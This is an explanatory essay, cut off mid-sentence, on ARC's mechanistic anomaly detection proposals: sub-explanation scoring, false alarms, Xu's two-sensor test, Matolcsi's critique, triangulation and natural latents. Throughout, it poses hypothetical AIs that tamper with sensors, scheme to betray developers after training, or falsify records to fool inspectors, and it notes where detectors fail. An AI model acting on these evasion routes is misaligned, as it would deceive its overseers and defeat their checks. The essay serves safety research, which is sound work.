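The scientists can exclude coincidences by explaining the correlation between the sensors instead of the A-B patterns. Coincidences make up about 2.4% of the patterns but contribute nothing to the correlation. Acorns do contribute to it, and so would a machine built to convince the scientists that a glider was there. Some unwanted causes will probably remain however precisely the scientists describe what they want explained.

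### Scoring a prediction by its least favourable explanation

The Alignment Research Center's solution is to assume the worst about which mechanisms are bad. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, and only one of them operates at a time. If their probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the diamond appears safe with probability p₁ + … + p_N, and each reason has a share of that total. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but careful preparation of the trusted set may let them put an upper limit on the bad reasons' combined share. The algorithm then has five steps:

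1. Find an explanation π of why the diamond so often appears safe on the trusted set.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons.
3. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted set.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of the prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The smallest of these amounts is the input's score.
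5. Flag the input if its score is small.

Let c(π′, D) be the fraction of the effect on the trusted set D that a sub-explanation π′ accounts for, and c(π′, x*) the fraction of the prediction on the new input. The score is then:

score(x*) = the minimum of c(π′, x*) over all π′ ⊆ π with c(π′, D) ≥ 1 − ε

The complete set of good reasons is always plausibly good, because it leaves out less than ε of the effect. The score is therefore at most the fraction of the prediction that good reasons account for, so a prediction that rests entirely on bad reasons scores 0.

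For example, suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons: nobody tries to steal it (a share of 0.70), the lock keeps a thief out (0.25), a guard stops a thief (0.049), or a thief takes it and fakes the picture (0.001). With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good sub-explanation has to cover at least 0.99 of the effect.

| Sub-explanation | Share of the effect covered | Plausibly good? | Covers a night when the guard stops a thief? | Covers a night with a faked picture? |
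|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four reasons | 1.000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All except the fake | 0.999 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All except the guard | 0.951 | No | No | Yes |
| All except the lock | 0.750 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only two sub-explanations are plausibly good. Both cover a night when the guard stops a thief, so that night scores 1 and passes. One of them leaves out faked pictures, so a night with a faked picture scores 0 and the detector flags it. If the lock accounted for 60% of a prediction and tampering for 40%, the score would be 0.6, and whether the detector flagged it would depend on the threshold.

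Any ε from 0.001 to just under 0.049 gives these verdicts. With ε = 0.0005, the detector could not drop the fake, so it would let the fake pass. With ε = 0.05, it could drop the guard, so it would raise an alarm whenever the guard was the reason. In general, the method separates good reasons from bad ones perfectly when the smallest good reason has a larger share than all the bad reasons combined.

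Developers can estimate a safe value of ε from the size of the trusted set. If people check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no tampering, they can be about 95% confident that tampering occurs in less than 1% of cases. They need to check roughly 3/ε cases, so a limit of one in a million would require about three million. They also have to recognise tampering when they see it, and the difficulty of doing so motivated the proposal.

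Real explanations don't divide so neatly into separate reasons, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges. Suppose the lock and the guard both protected the diamond on every trusted night, and either would have been enough. A sub-explanation that leaves out the guard still accounts for all those nights. If a thief later picks the lock and the guard catches him, that sub-explanation doesn't cover the prediction that the diamond is safe, so the detector raises an alarm.

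### Many small reasons

The method fails completely when an effect has many small causes. Suppose the diamond appears safe for 200 reasons, each with a share of 0.5%, and ε is still 0.01. A sub-explanation that leaves out any one reason still covers 99.5% of the effect, so it is plausibly good. This means that for any reason a new prediction rests on, some plausibly good sub-explanation omits it. Every input therefore scores 0, and the detector flags them all, including ordinary inputs like those in the trusted set.

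The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme example in which a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion. If a new prediction depends on kind number 79,927,168, the detector cannot distinguish that kind from sensor tampering. The center suggests two remedies. One is to make ε so small that leaving out any one reason would leave too much unexplained. With 200 reasons, an ε of 0.004 would do, but it is safe only if tampering has a share below 0.4%. By the rule above, developers would need more than three billion clean cases in the example with a billion reasons.

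The other remedy is to have the AI produce plans that rely on the reasons in about their usual proportions. At most a fraction ε of its plans would then rely on bad reasons, even if nobody could say which ones. This would limit how often tampering occurs, but it would also limit the planner, which is meant to find unusually good plans.

The center calls this kind of false alarm "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable", and is much more concerned about alarms when the AI protects the diamond in a new way. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, was similarly optimistic about familiar situations. Suppose a model behaves well in a million cases. If it misbehaved much more often than once in a million, it would probably have done so already. Xu thinks a detector could therefore flag every mechanism that didn't appear in those cases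 and raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. People could inspect each flagged mechanism and add the harmless ones to an accepted list.

The estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but not necessarily for all rare mechanisms together. If there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, a million cases can include at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would use a kind that is not among those cases. The detector's false alarm rate depends on how many rare mechanisms the network has, which nobody knows for large networks.

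### Splitting an explanation by an irrelevant detail

If a sub-explanation can divide the trusted cases arbitrarily, even a network with one simple mechanism can appear to have many rare ones. ARC's glider post describes this problem. For any event X, such as particular cells being alive or dead, the argument "sometimes a glider travels from A to B" splits into two, even if X has nothing to do with gliders. One argument covers gliders that travel when X happens, and the other covers those that travel when it doesn't.

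The same trick works on the vault. A new input has many unrelated yes-or-no details, such as whether the guard's shift began on an even-numbered minute. If ten of these details each match on half of all nights, all ten match on about one night in 1,000. If X is the event that all ten match, the argument "X doesn't happen, and the diamond stays where it is" still covers 99.9% of the trusted set, so it is plausibly good when ε = 0.01. But it doesn't cover the new input, because X happens there. Every input has some combination of details that is rare enough, so the detector would flag everything.

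The argument is logically sound. Showing that X is usually false, and that Y follows when X is false, does show that Y is common, even if the second step never uses the assumption that X is false. The Alignment Research Center therefore says its method depends on which sub-explanations are available to the search. Choosing one should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad.

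ARC suggests two ways to build this restriction into the method:

- *Ignore unused assumptions.* If the reasoning about the diamond never uses the assumption that X is false, the argument should still cover inputs where X is true, because the same reasoning works there.
- *Fix one explanation first.* Instead of searching all arguments that explain the trusted set, find a single explanation π and search only its parts. If π doesn't mention X, then "X is usually false, and the diamond stays where it is when X is false" is not a part of π.

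ARC finds both ideas plausible but has not worked out either in detail. Ignoring unused assumptions requires a way to tell whether an argument uses an assumption or only includes it in a step where it makes no difference. Searching the parts of a single explanation moves some of the difficulty to finding that explanation. If that explanation already split the quiet nights into a thousand cases, its parts would include the same harmful sub-explanations.

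An alternative is to prefer the simplest argument that covers most of the effect. Splitting an argument by an irrelevant event makes it longer, so this preference would rule it out. It might also exclude rare causes such as acorns, because an argument about gliders alone is shorter than one about gliders and acorns. ARC originally hoped this approach would work, in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC still thinks it works better than other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but doesn't think it always works, and by 2022 had stopped concentrating on it. It could fail if a single general argument covers both good and bad cases. For example, "The camera shows whatever the plan arranges for it to show" is shorter than an account of atoms and light, but it also covers tampering.

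### Xu's attempts to define "for the normal reason"

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* says that formally defining an anomalous mechanism is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the interview with Filan, Xu tried two ways of making the idea more precise.

One version closely follows the algorithm above. We check whether any heuristic argument explains 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but fails to explain its behaviour on the new input. If one does, the behaviour on this input comes from a part of the model that accounted for at most 0.1% of that variance. Taken literally, "any heuristic argument" includes arguments split by irrelevant events, so this version would flag everything without one of ARC's restrictions.

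Xu's other statement uses two sensors, a camera and a scale, and compares why each reports a diamond with why both do. As in the small model with a camera and a pressure plate, the sensors usually agree because both depend on the diamond. Xu would like to ask whether they are correlated for the normal reason, but correlation can't be measured in a single case, so he considers a third quantity, the AND of the sensors, which is true when both report a diamond. The detector searches for mechanisms to leave out so that the remaining explanation still implies each sensor's report separately but no longer implies that both report a diamond.

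Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. It makes sense only because a heuristic argument doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from its premises. Noise occasionally makes either sensor report a diamond that isn't there. In training, both do so at once perhaps one time in a thousand or one in a million, so an explanation can assume this never happens and still account for almost all the agreement between the sensors. But if someone tampers with both sensors, an explanation with that assumption can't account for why their AND is true. When the diamond is really there, the detector can't leave out the link from the diamond to the AND, because that link explains nearly all the agreement in training.

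This is also one of Xu's reasons for not using an ordinary probability distribution as the estimator. If a distribution assigns probability 1 to the camera reporting a diamond and probability 1 to the scale reporting one, it must also assign probability 1 to both reporting one. ARC wants an estimator that can assign probability 1 to each report without assigning it to both together.

Requiring a separate explanation for each sensor is meant to let a detector accept a diamond that is safe for a new reason, as long as it appears on the sensors for the usual reason. Xu illustrates this with a robber, a threat that never appeared in training, and five levers that each cost $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor show a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. The cheapest plan that looks good is to pull the last two,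 for $2. A detector that flagged every new mechanism would reject both this plan and the $3 wall.

Xu's test should flag the $2 plan but not the wall plan. Under the wall plan, an explanation of the camera's report has to include the wall keeping the diamond safe. It also has to include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors, because that link was needed in training, so it must also include the conclusion that both sensors report a diamond. Under the $2 plan, an explanation can account for each sensor through its own lever, without that conclusion.

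Filan objected that the AI's intention is a common cause. If a capable AI wants both sensors to report a diamond, they will, so its intention explains the two reports together just as well as it explains each one. Xu answered that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so the explanation has to describe how the action affects each sensor. He also called this part confusing, and said it was simpler for a model that only predicts than for one that chooses actions. If an AI always tries to make the diamond appear safe, developers also have to know that it wasn't tampering in the trusted cases. Xu suggested comparing it with a randomly initialised policy, which would be too incoherent to hack every sensor.

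Both statements assume that one can add or remove mechanisms separately. Xu doubts that programs divide up this way and expects "an entire layered mess of different mechanisms constantly interacting with each other". In that case, one mechanism's share would have no clear meaning, and the algorithm would need another way to determine what a sub-explanation may leave out.

### Matolcsi's objections

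David Matolcsi's 2025 criticism of ARC's plans also covered mechanistic anomaly detection, where his main worry was false alarms. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. He found it hard to believe that any definition would count this defence as the usual reason and still flag tampering. His colleagues agreed that such outlandish defences would set off a detector that relied only on examples, but he expected constant alarms, even when a robber merely used a different type of drill. He added that the disagreement might not be meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

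ARC researcher Jacob Hilton listed false alarms among his main worries in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. He reported that Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them. Hilton regards anomaly detection mainly as a proof of concept that ARC may revise. He thinks the best argument for the research is that a formal theory of explanation good enough for neural networks would probably be useful for something.

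Matolcsi also doubted that the method would catch a scheming model, one that behaves well only until it can safely betray its developers. When such a model turns on them, it could still be acting for its usual reason, gaining as much power as possible in the long run. Defining the usual reason more narrowly might catch the betrayal but would also produce more false alarms.

Xu gives a partial answer in his interview, similar to Christiano's reply to Varma about a model that always decided to tell the truth on the trusted set. Xu imagines an AI whose training ends on day 40 and which checks the date every day, planning to attack on day 50. On day 50 the check comes out differently for the first time, and the detector raises an alarm. But as Xu points out, a detector that treats every such change as suspicious would also flag a harmless model the first time it sees the year 2024, which is the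 kind of false alarm Matolcsi predicted.

Like Christiano's reply, this answer depends on the model never having misbehaved in training. Matolcsi suspects that no trusted set can be both varied enough to be useful and free of small, unnoticed subversive acts. If such acts account for 2% of the apparently good behaviour and developers have set ε at 1%, the detector cannot leave out the mechanism behind them, so it will accept the same mechanism later.

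ARC often studied an easier problem, which it calls safe distillation, to avoid defining an anomaly in general. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to catch these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi agreed that this makes the question clear, but could not see how the slow model would help to answer it. For instance, the slow model might play chess by searching every possible line of play, and the fast one might be a neural network. The two would often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activations with parts of the search.

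ARC also had an idea for telling tampering from honest new defences, which relies on half-finished tampering often looking inconsistent. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras and someone deletes half its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI was defending the diamond honestly, deleting half its actions might let a thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. The detector would look for any subset of the AI's actions that leads the predictor to forecast inconsistent pictures. This resembles Xu's test with the two sensors, except that it removes actions instead of parts of an explanation.

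Matolcsi thought this was clever and might sometimes be useful, but he had four objections:

- ARC had no concrete method, and the idea had little connection with its work on explanations. If the detector deleted parts of an explanation, it might delete a fact such as "gravity is constant", and he had no idea whether the predicted pictures would then be inconsistent.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. Twenty actions have about a million subsets, and sixty have about 10¹⁸. He expected that an efficient search could probably deal with this.
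- An AI could hire people to fake all the pictures. Deleting some of its actions might stop the whole scheme, but would be unlikely to leave it half finished.
- A thief might tamper with the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's actions would leave half of the cameras undefended, so the pictures would disagree and the detector would flag an honest AI.

ARC accepted the last objection as a weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. Christiano's 2026 replies are about the search for explanations and don't resolve this objection or the false alarms. Even in 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of it would work, and gave a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years.

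## Picking out the diamond itself and not its usual history

A detector that learns the usual reason from examples learns a whole history: nobody broke in, so the diamond stayed in the vault, so light from it reached the camera. The owner cares only that the diamond stays, even if it stays for a new reason. Matolcsi's AI does what the owner wants by shooting down a swarm of nanobots that try to steal the diamond, but no trusted case contains that reason for the diamond staying.

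### New defences and new tricks

The Alignment Research Center describes the problem with three causal paths, each of which ends with a camera showing the diamond and a pressure plate registering its weight:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, and both sensors show it.
2. Somebody tries to steal it and a clever defence stops them, so it is safe, and both sensors show it.
3. A robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors.

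The explanations for the quiet night and the failed robbery both go through "the diamond is safe", while the explanation for the tampering bypasses it. But if the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, an explanation based only on the absence of thieves covers every trusted case and neither the clever defence nor the tampering. The detector then flags both, and the owner cannot tell which alarm matters. Adding some failed robberies to the trusted set would help with the defences used in them, but a capable AI is useful largely because it can find others.

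The center proposed experiments in a toy environment with the same structure. A robot moves around a grid, pushing rocks of various colours and weights. A diamond sits on a plate that measures the weight on it, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The robot can trap the robber, or it can arrange for diamond-coloured objects to be in front of the cameras and for something of the right weight to end up on the plate. If no robot in the trusted set ever trapped a robber, both plans are new.

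In the Game of Life, the clever defence corresponds to a glider gun. If a gun forms by chance and sends a stream of gliders past sensors A and B, a person would say that a glider caused each A-B pattern. But ARC's explanation of the patterns includes the step where a glider's five cells appear at random in the starting grid, and these gliders came from the gun instead. The scientists therefore have an anomaly detector rather than the glider detector they wanted. They could add examples with guns to the trusted set, but they may have no reliable ones. Perhaps guns appear only in worlds with sophisticated AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors in ways that fool the people labelling the examples. ARC thinks an anomaly detector would still be useful but would not solve ELK.

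The Alignment Research Center had some reasons to continue anyway. A planner that must avoid some new mechanisms might still outperform people, because it could use plans too complicated for anyone to understand as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. And when the worry is that a model will turn on its developers, flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to review may be enough. The center's main reason was that the problem might be solvable.

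### A cure with no precedent

Vaniver, a commenter on the center's post, thought that in the important cases people typically want things to happen for unusual reasons. Guarding a diamond means keeping things as they are, but people also want AI systems to do things nobody has done, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer. No one can check that a new drug cures the cancer for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

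Vaniver also suggested a possible solution. There may be no normal reason for the cure, but there is something like a normal reason why a healthy patient looks healthy. Christiano agreed, and wanted the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason but did not mind why the patient stayed healthy. The detector would then check only the part of the history from the patient's health to the evidence of it, and the drug could work in any way.

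This answer requires the thing people want to be familiar, even if the means of getting it are not. Vaniver doubted that it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy. Nobody has seen a working one, so there is no usual connection between the sphere working and what its instruments show. Developers might instead look for familiar effects, such as power reaching a city, but then they would be checking the sphere's effects one at a time.

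Christiano was more confident in ARC's choice of research topic than in any particular way of handling new means. He thought ELK and deceptive alignment were hard and worth solving even without new means, and that nobody could say much about the harder case, which includes them, before solving the easier one.

### Triangulating with two sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees no way to separate the diamond from its history with only one sensor. A good reading has a long chain of causes, and the reading doesn't show which of them the owner means. A second sensor helps because its chain of causes overlaps with the first. The camera's picture depends on the light, the diamond, the lock and the absence of thieves, while the plate's reading depends on the weight and those same last three causes. The diamond is the first shared cause we reach when we trace both chains back from the sensors,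 so ARC calls it the latest common cause.

The center applies this idea by adding the condition from Xu's two-sensor test to its search for the least favourable sub-explanation. The sub-explanation must now account separately for each sensor's reading on the new input. If one can do this without explaining the agreement between the sensors, the detector raises an alarm.

The small model of a camera and a pressure plate makes this concrete. Let t be 1 when a thief has taken the diamond and rigged both sensors, and 0 otherwise:

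c = d + t + n₁

p = d + t + n₂

The diamond is there 60% of the time, as before, and suppose the predictor gives tampering a probability of 0.01%. Covariance propagation then gives Cov(c, p) = Var(d) + Var(t) + 2Cov(d, t), which is 0.24 + 0.0001 − 0.00012. Nearly all of it comes from the diamond. The search can therefore keep and drop the following links:

| Link | Kept or dropped | Why |
|---|---|---|
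| No theft → diamond safe | Kept | The trusted set depends on it |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Kept | After a failed robbery, neither reading makes sense without it |
| Diamond safe → camera, and diamond safe → plate | Kept | The trusted set depends on them |
| Var(diamond safe) → Cov(camera, plate) | Kept | It supplies almost all the covariance |
| Tampering → camera, and tampering → plate | Kept | After tampering, neither reading makes sense without them |
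| Var(tampering) → Cov(camera, plate) | Dropped | It supplies about 0.04% of the covariance |

With these links, the search has to explain the agreement after a clever defence but not after tampering, so the detector passes the defence and flags the theft, as in Xu's example of the wall and the levers. A robber's plan is also a common cause of the two faked readings, but the search may leave it out because such plans contributed so little to the agreement in the trusted set.

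This account has the same problem as Xu's, because correlation isn't defined for a single input. The obvious substitute is to multiply the two readings' distances from their averages. When both readings are 1 and both averages are about 0.6, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After a clever defence, d is 0.4 above its average in both equations, so the diamond accounts for all of the 0.16. After a theft, d is 0.6 below its average in both, which gives 0.36. A missing diamond normally makes both sensors read low together, so by this measure it explains more than twice the actual agreement, and the detector would pass the fake. Any workable definition has to distinguish agreement that there is a diamond from agreement that there isn't. Xu's version does so by counting only cases where both sensors report a diamond.

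Triangulation also helps only with novelty that comes before the diamond in the causal chain. If the AI replaces a broken camera with an unfamiliar kind, the diamond is still the common cause of both readings, but one link from it is new, so the detector might well flag the repair.

ARC hopes the method would accept a glider that comes from a gun, and also one that reaches B only because some machinery travels ahead of it and clears away the debris. The method is more likely to accept the second kind if the scientists identify gliders by the exact delay of 100 steps between the sensors, because the glider's own motion still produces that delay even when it needs help to survive.

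None of this went beyond a sketch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it was not sure the method would work, although it looked plausible for simple schemes such as cumulant propagation. ARC put it aside until it knew more about how explanations and attribution would behave. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi describes triangulation as a forerunner of ARC's later test for half-finished tampering. He says the test remained an afterthought in ARC's work on anomaly detection.

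### What counts as a strawberry

The same method also applies to more familiar objects, sometimes with surprising results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has often discussed how to get a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC thinks its approach should solve this problem, even if the AI had to fight a military campaign to protect the convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth, and even if an equally elaborate plan could deliver a fake that no human would notice.

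People recognise strawberries by features that occur together, such as their shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. ARC imagines an AI that starts with a probability distribution over states of the world and simulates physics forward. The starting distribution already includes strawberries, because any description of the world would have to mention that supermarkets stock objects with all these features. The AI can also derive the features from seeds, which carry sets of genes that go together. An object on a plate then counts as a strawberry if it produces the right observations and if every argument that explains 99.9999% of the correlation among those observations also covers this case.

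| Object on the plate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation that looks and tastes right | Not a strawberry | The observations don't come from a strawberry's physical properties |
| An atom-for-atom replica | Not a strawberry | The physical properties are right, but a copying machine is the reason they occur together |
| Fruit of a plant grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome | Not a strawberry | The usual biology produced the fruit, but sequencing and synthesis are the reason its genes occur together |
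| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Strawberry | Its properties have their usual origin, and nothing disturbed them on the way |
| A strawberry that broke in transit and that someone rebuilt to look as good as new | Not a strawberry, with a reservation | The rebuilding preserved its properties, where normally they last because nothing disturbs them |

The laboratory imitation is the most important case for sensor tampering, and the conclusion about it depends on whether imitations that pass every test account for less than a millionth of the correlation in the training data. To meet that condition, the tests must be strict enough to exclude nearly all existing fakes.

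The one acceptance in the table is also less certain than it appears. If no robot has picked a strawberry before, the usual explanation for fruit on a plate involves human pickers. The detector then has to separate why a strawberry's features occur together from why they appeared on this plate, and triangulation, the method meant to do this, is untested.

Christiano, who wrote the post, defends rejecting the atomic replica by changing what he wants the detector to find. He now wants it to find whatever inside the model gives rise to the correlation among strawberry features, and no longer thinks that a certain arrangement of atoms that behaves like a strawberry is a plausible target. In one model the source of the correlation might be strawberries as basic objects in the starting distribution, and in another the ancestry that strawberries share. A perfect copy preserves neither. In practice,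 a copying machine could also reproduce some of a strawberry's properties and leave out others, so the quality of the copy depends on whoever designed the machine.

For people, the strict verdict seems right, because most of us care about survival and would not accept a perfect copy as a replacement. It is much harder to see why someone who wants to eat a strawberry should refuse one from a regrown plant. Growers already clone strawberry plants from runners, stems that grow along the ground. A detector trained on fruit from these plants would accept a clone from a runner but reject a genetically identical clone from a laboratory.

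Medicine is a harder test because people want both the original patient and an unusual history. A surgeon who reconstructs a crushed leg does to the patient roughly what the rebuilder did to the strawberry. ARC's reservation about the strawberry is that, ideally, the rebuilt one should count exactly when the smashed one would have, and people decide whether it would. By that standard, the reconstructed patient should count, because an injured patient is still the patient. Gene therapy is more awkward because the patient's working gene was made in a laboratory, like the regrown strawberry's. A detector that looked for health with its usual genetic origin would reject the kind of cure that Vaniver had in mind. Developers could avoid this by choosing observations that point to the patient's present condition rather than its origins, but then their choice of observations, rather than the definition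 of a usual reason, would decide the case.

### Which thing the detector tracks

Triangulation finds a common cause of some readings, but it does not establish that this cause is what people mean by "diamond". An older article, *ontology identification*, makes a related point using AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that learns from its inputs. Someone could get AIXI to show its webcam many pictures of diamonds, but that is not the same as getting it to fill the world with diamonds.

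The article also gives a hypothetical example in which programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They teach their AI atomic physics, and it represents carbon atoms as basic elements of the world. If the programmers define diamonds in terms of these atoms and the AI later discovers protons and neutrons, the definition may no longer match anything in its model, even though the diamonds have not changed.

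Christiano returned to this problem in August 2026, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. ARC is trying to explain computations, where it can define exactly what it is explaining. It then plans to move on to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. The remaining step is to point to latent structure that nobody knows how to define, and he called this the main "philosophically tangled part". He would like to say that the presence of a diamond is the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some ideas about why that should work, but says they are far from complete.

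Much depends on the word "causes", which brings back the problem of deviant causal chains. The lock, the guard, the light in the room and the people who decided which cases to trust also help to cause the regularities. One commenter asked how anyone would know whether a mechanism that reliably detects something labelled "diamond" tracks diamonds, pictures or descriptions of diamonds, the habits of the people who labelled the data, or some accidental correlate. The same commenter had tried a small experiment with mathematical implications whose truth a proof checker had verified, writing each one in several formal and ordinary-language versions. A probe predicted the labels well within one way of writing them but did little better than chance on other wordings with similar meanings, so it had apparently learned something about the wording. This is an informal result from one person, but a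 diamond detector would have to avoid the same kind of failure.

Another commenter argued that no fact inside a model could settle which of its distinctions matter. A network's weights determine what it computes, but there are endlessly many accurate ways to summarise that computation, and a complete account of the mechanism doesn't determine which summary people need. The commenter compared this to judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted, which depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, the effects on other people and whether the employee could have asked. On this view, mechanistic explanations can give strong assurance only about narrow properties that people have already specified, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have.

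This objection is much stronger against "what the manager wanted" than against "the diamond is in the vault", which is a fairly ordinary physical claim. ARC also doesn't rely only on facts inside the model. People choose the sensors, the trusted cases and the regularity to be explained, and all of these connect the model's internals to things outside it. But the commenter is right that the choice comes from people. If two candidates fit everything people have pointed to, knowing more about the network won't determine which one they meant.

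### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when the concepts in one mind or model are guaranteed to match those in another. Two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. In practice, though, people manage to understand one another. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have nearly all the candidates for its meaning. Researchers also find concepts they recognise inside neural networks.

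Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is Λ, and each agent's variable accounts for everything that connects the observations. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
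- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. Measuring any moderately large region gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed motions of molecules in two distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The bias of a die is another example. After 1,000 rolls, the first 500 and the last 500 give about the same estimate of the bias, and the two sets of rolls are independent once the bias is known.

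Their main theorem is that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, it can be read off either observation, so the information about it is part of what connects X₁ and X₂. Anything connecting them has to pass through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain that information. In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. If Alice's variable is always computable from Bob's, it must then be computable from X₁ and, by the same argument, from X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

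If "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent, even a predictor with very alien concepts would have to contain enough information to work it out, provided that it agreed with people about the two observations and accounted for what connects them. This would partly answer the objection about endlessly many summaries, because some variables are special for reasons unrelated to human purposes. But natural latents don't always exist. In the exact case, each of the two observations must fix some shared quantity with certainty, and the observations must be independent once that quantity is known. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

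Sensor tampering causes a more specific problem. In the two-sensor vault without tampering, d is very nearly a natural latent, because each reading shows whether the diamond is there and the noise terms are unrelated. With tampering, each reading shows d + t, or whether the diamond *appears* to be there, so d + t is the better natural latent. But d is still close to being one, since tampering happens only 0.01% of the time. Someone who knows d + t is missing about 0.0014 bits of information about d on average, out of about 0.97 bits in total.

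Wentworth and Lorell designed their theorem to tolerate small errors of this kind, which is useful for many purposes. But the approximate guarantee could still hold here if Alice had the concept "the diamond is there" and Bob had only the concept "both sensors show a diamond". Their concepts would differ on exactly the nights the detector is meant to catch. Choosing other observations might help. If X₁ and X₂ were the physical state of the pedestal at two different times, a rigged camera would not affect them. But people can't observe those states directly, and Alice and Bob have to agree on the observations before the theorem applies.

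The approximation can also fail on a larger scale. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, 50 bits is small next to a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's contains nothing.

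Wentworth and Lorell partly repaired this. They constructed a different latent for each agent, and the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the data. They later proved a general bound, but called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. One commenter thought the example undermined the hope of using natural latents to identify which concept people mean. Another replied that the two agents live in different worlds, and that a person and a language model probably don't differ in this way. But the two agents are in much the same position as a person who thinks the vault's camera feed copies what happens in the room and a predictor that knows somebody has cut the cable.

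### Asking what an investigation would find

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by falling back on Christiano's question about takeovers, which is how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. The question concerns what people would observe, so nobody has to define a diamond or a takeover. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass replica, it looks fine on camera, but a jeweller who examined it would notice, so the estimated chance of a bad report should rise as soon as the thief makes the swap. The estimator would work out this chance from an explanation of the model, without a jeweller visiting the vault, so developers could ask about investigations that would be far too expensive to carry out every time.

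A careful AI might arrange things so that an ordinary investigation finds nothing. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano therefore suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and carried out a large investigation at the most damning moment. Shutting the systems down would stop them from interfering with the inspectors, and choosing the moment would make it harder to hide evidence in advance. Christiano describes this approach as "far from bulletproof", but he thinks that being able to answer such questions would give developers most of what they want and would already require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

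This approach can fail in several ways, even for a diamond. A replica might be so good that no known test detects it. The inspectors might rely on records that an AI falsified long before the shutdown, or on people it had paid. The investigation could also change whether the diamond is there. If the thief plans to return the real diamond whenever the AI systems go offline, the inspectors would find it on its pedestal. The estimator would correctly report that they would find it, even though the diamond is gone every night that nobody investigates.

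These failures resemble those of the reporter that imitates an ideally thorough human. A large investigation can greatly reduce the number of tricks that work, but its result is still an observation.

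## Whether two reasons can be impossible to tell apart

Even if developers could say exactly which mechanisms count as the usual reason, they would still have to work out, in a reasonable time, which mechanism produced a particular prediction. ARC's plan depends on the conjecture that if two clearly different mechanisms can make a function f output 1, then some efficient procedure, which ARC calls a discriminator, can take any input x for which f(x) = 1 and determine which mechanism was responsible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

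The conjecture is easy to satisfy when the mechanisms are in separate parts of the function. For example, if f outputs 1 when a lock holds or a recording plays, the procedure can check the lock and the recording. The conjecture is hard to satisfy when a single calculation gives the same result for two different reasons.

### Numbers that pass for primes

The hardest case that Christiano could find when he wrote the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* in 2022 comes from testing whether a number n is prime. The Fermat test has three steps:

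1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n, called the base.
2. Raise a to the power n and find the remainder after dividing by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

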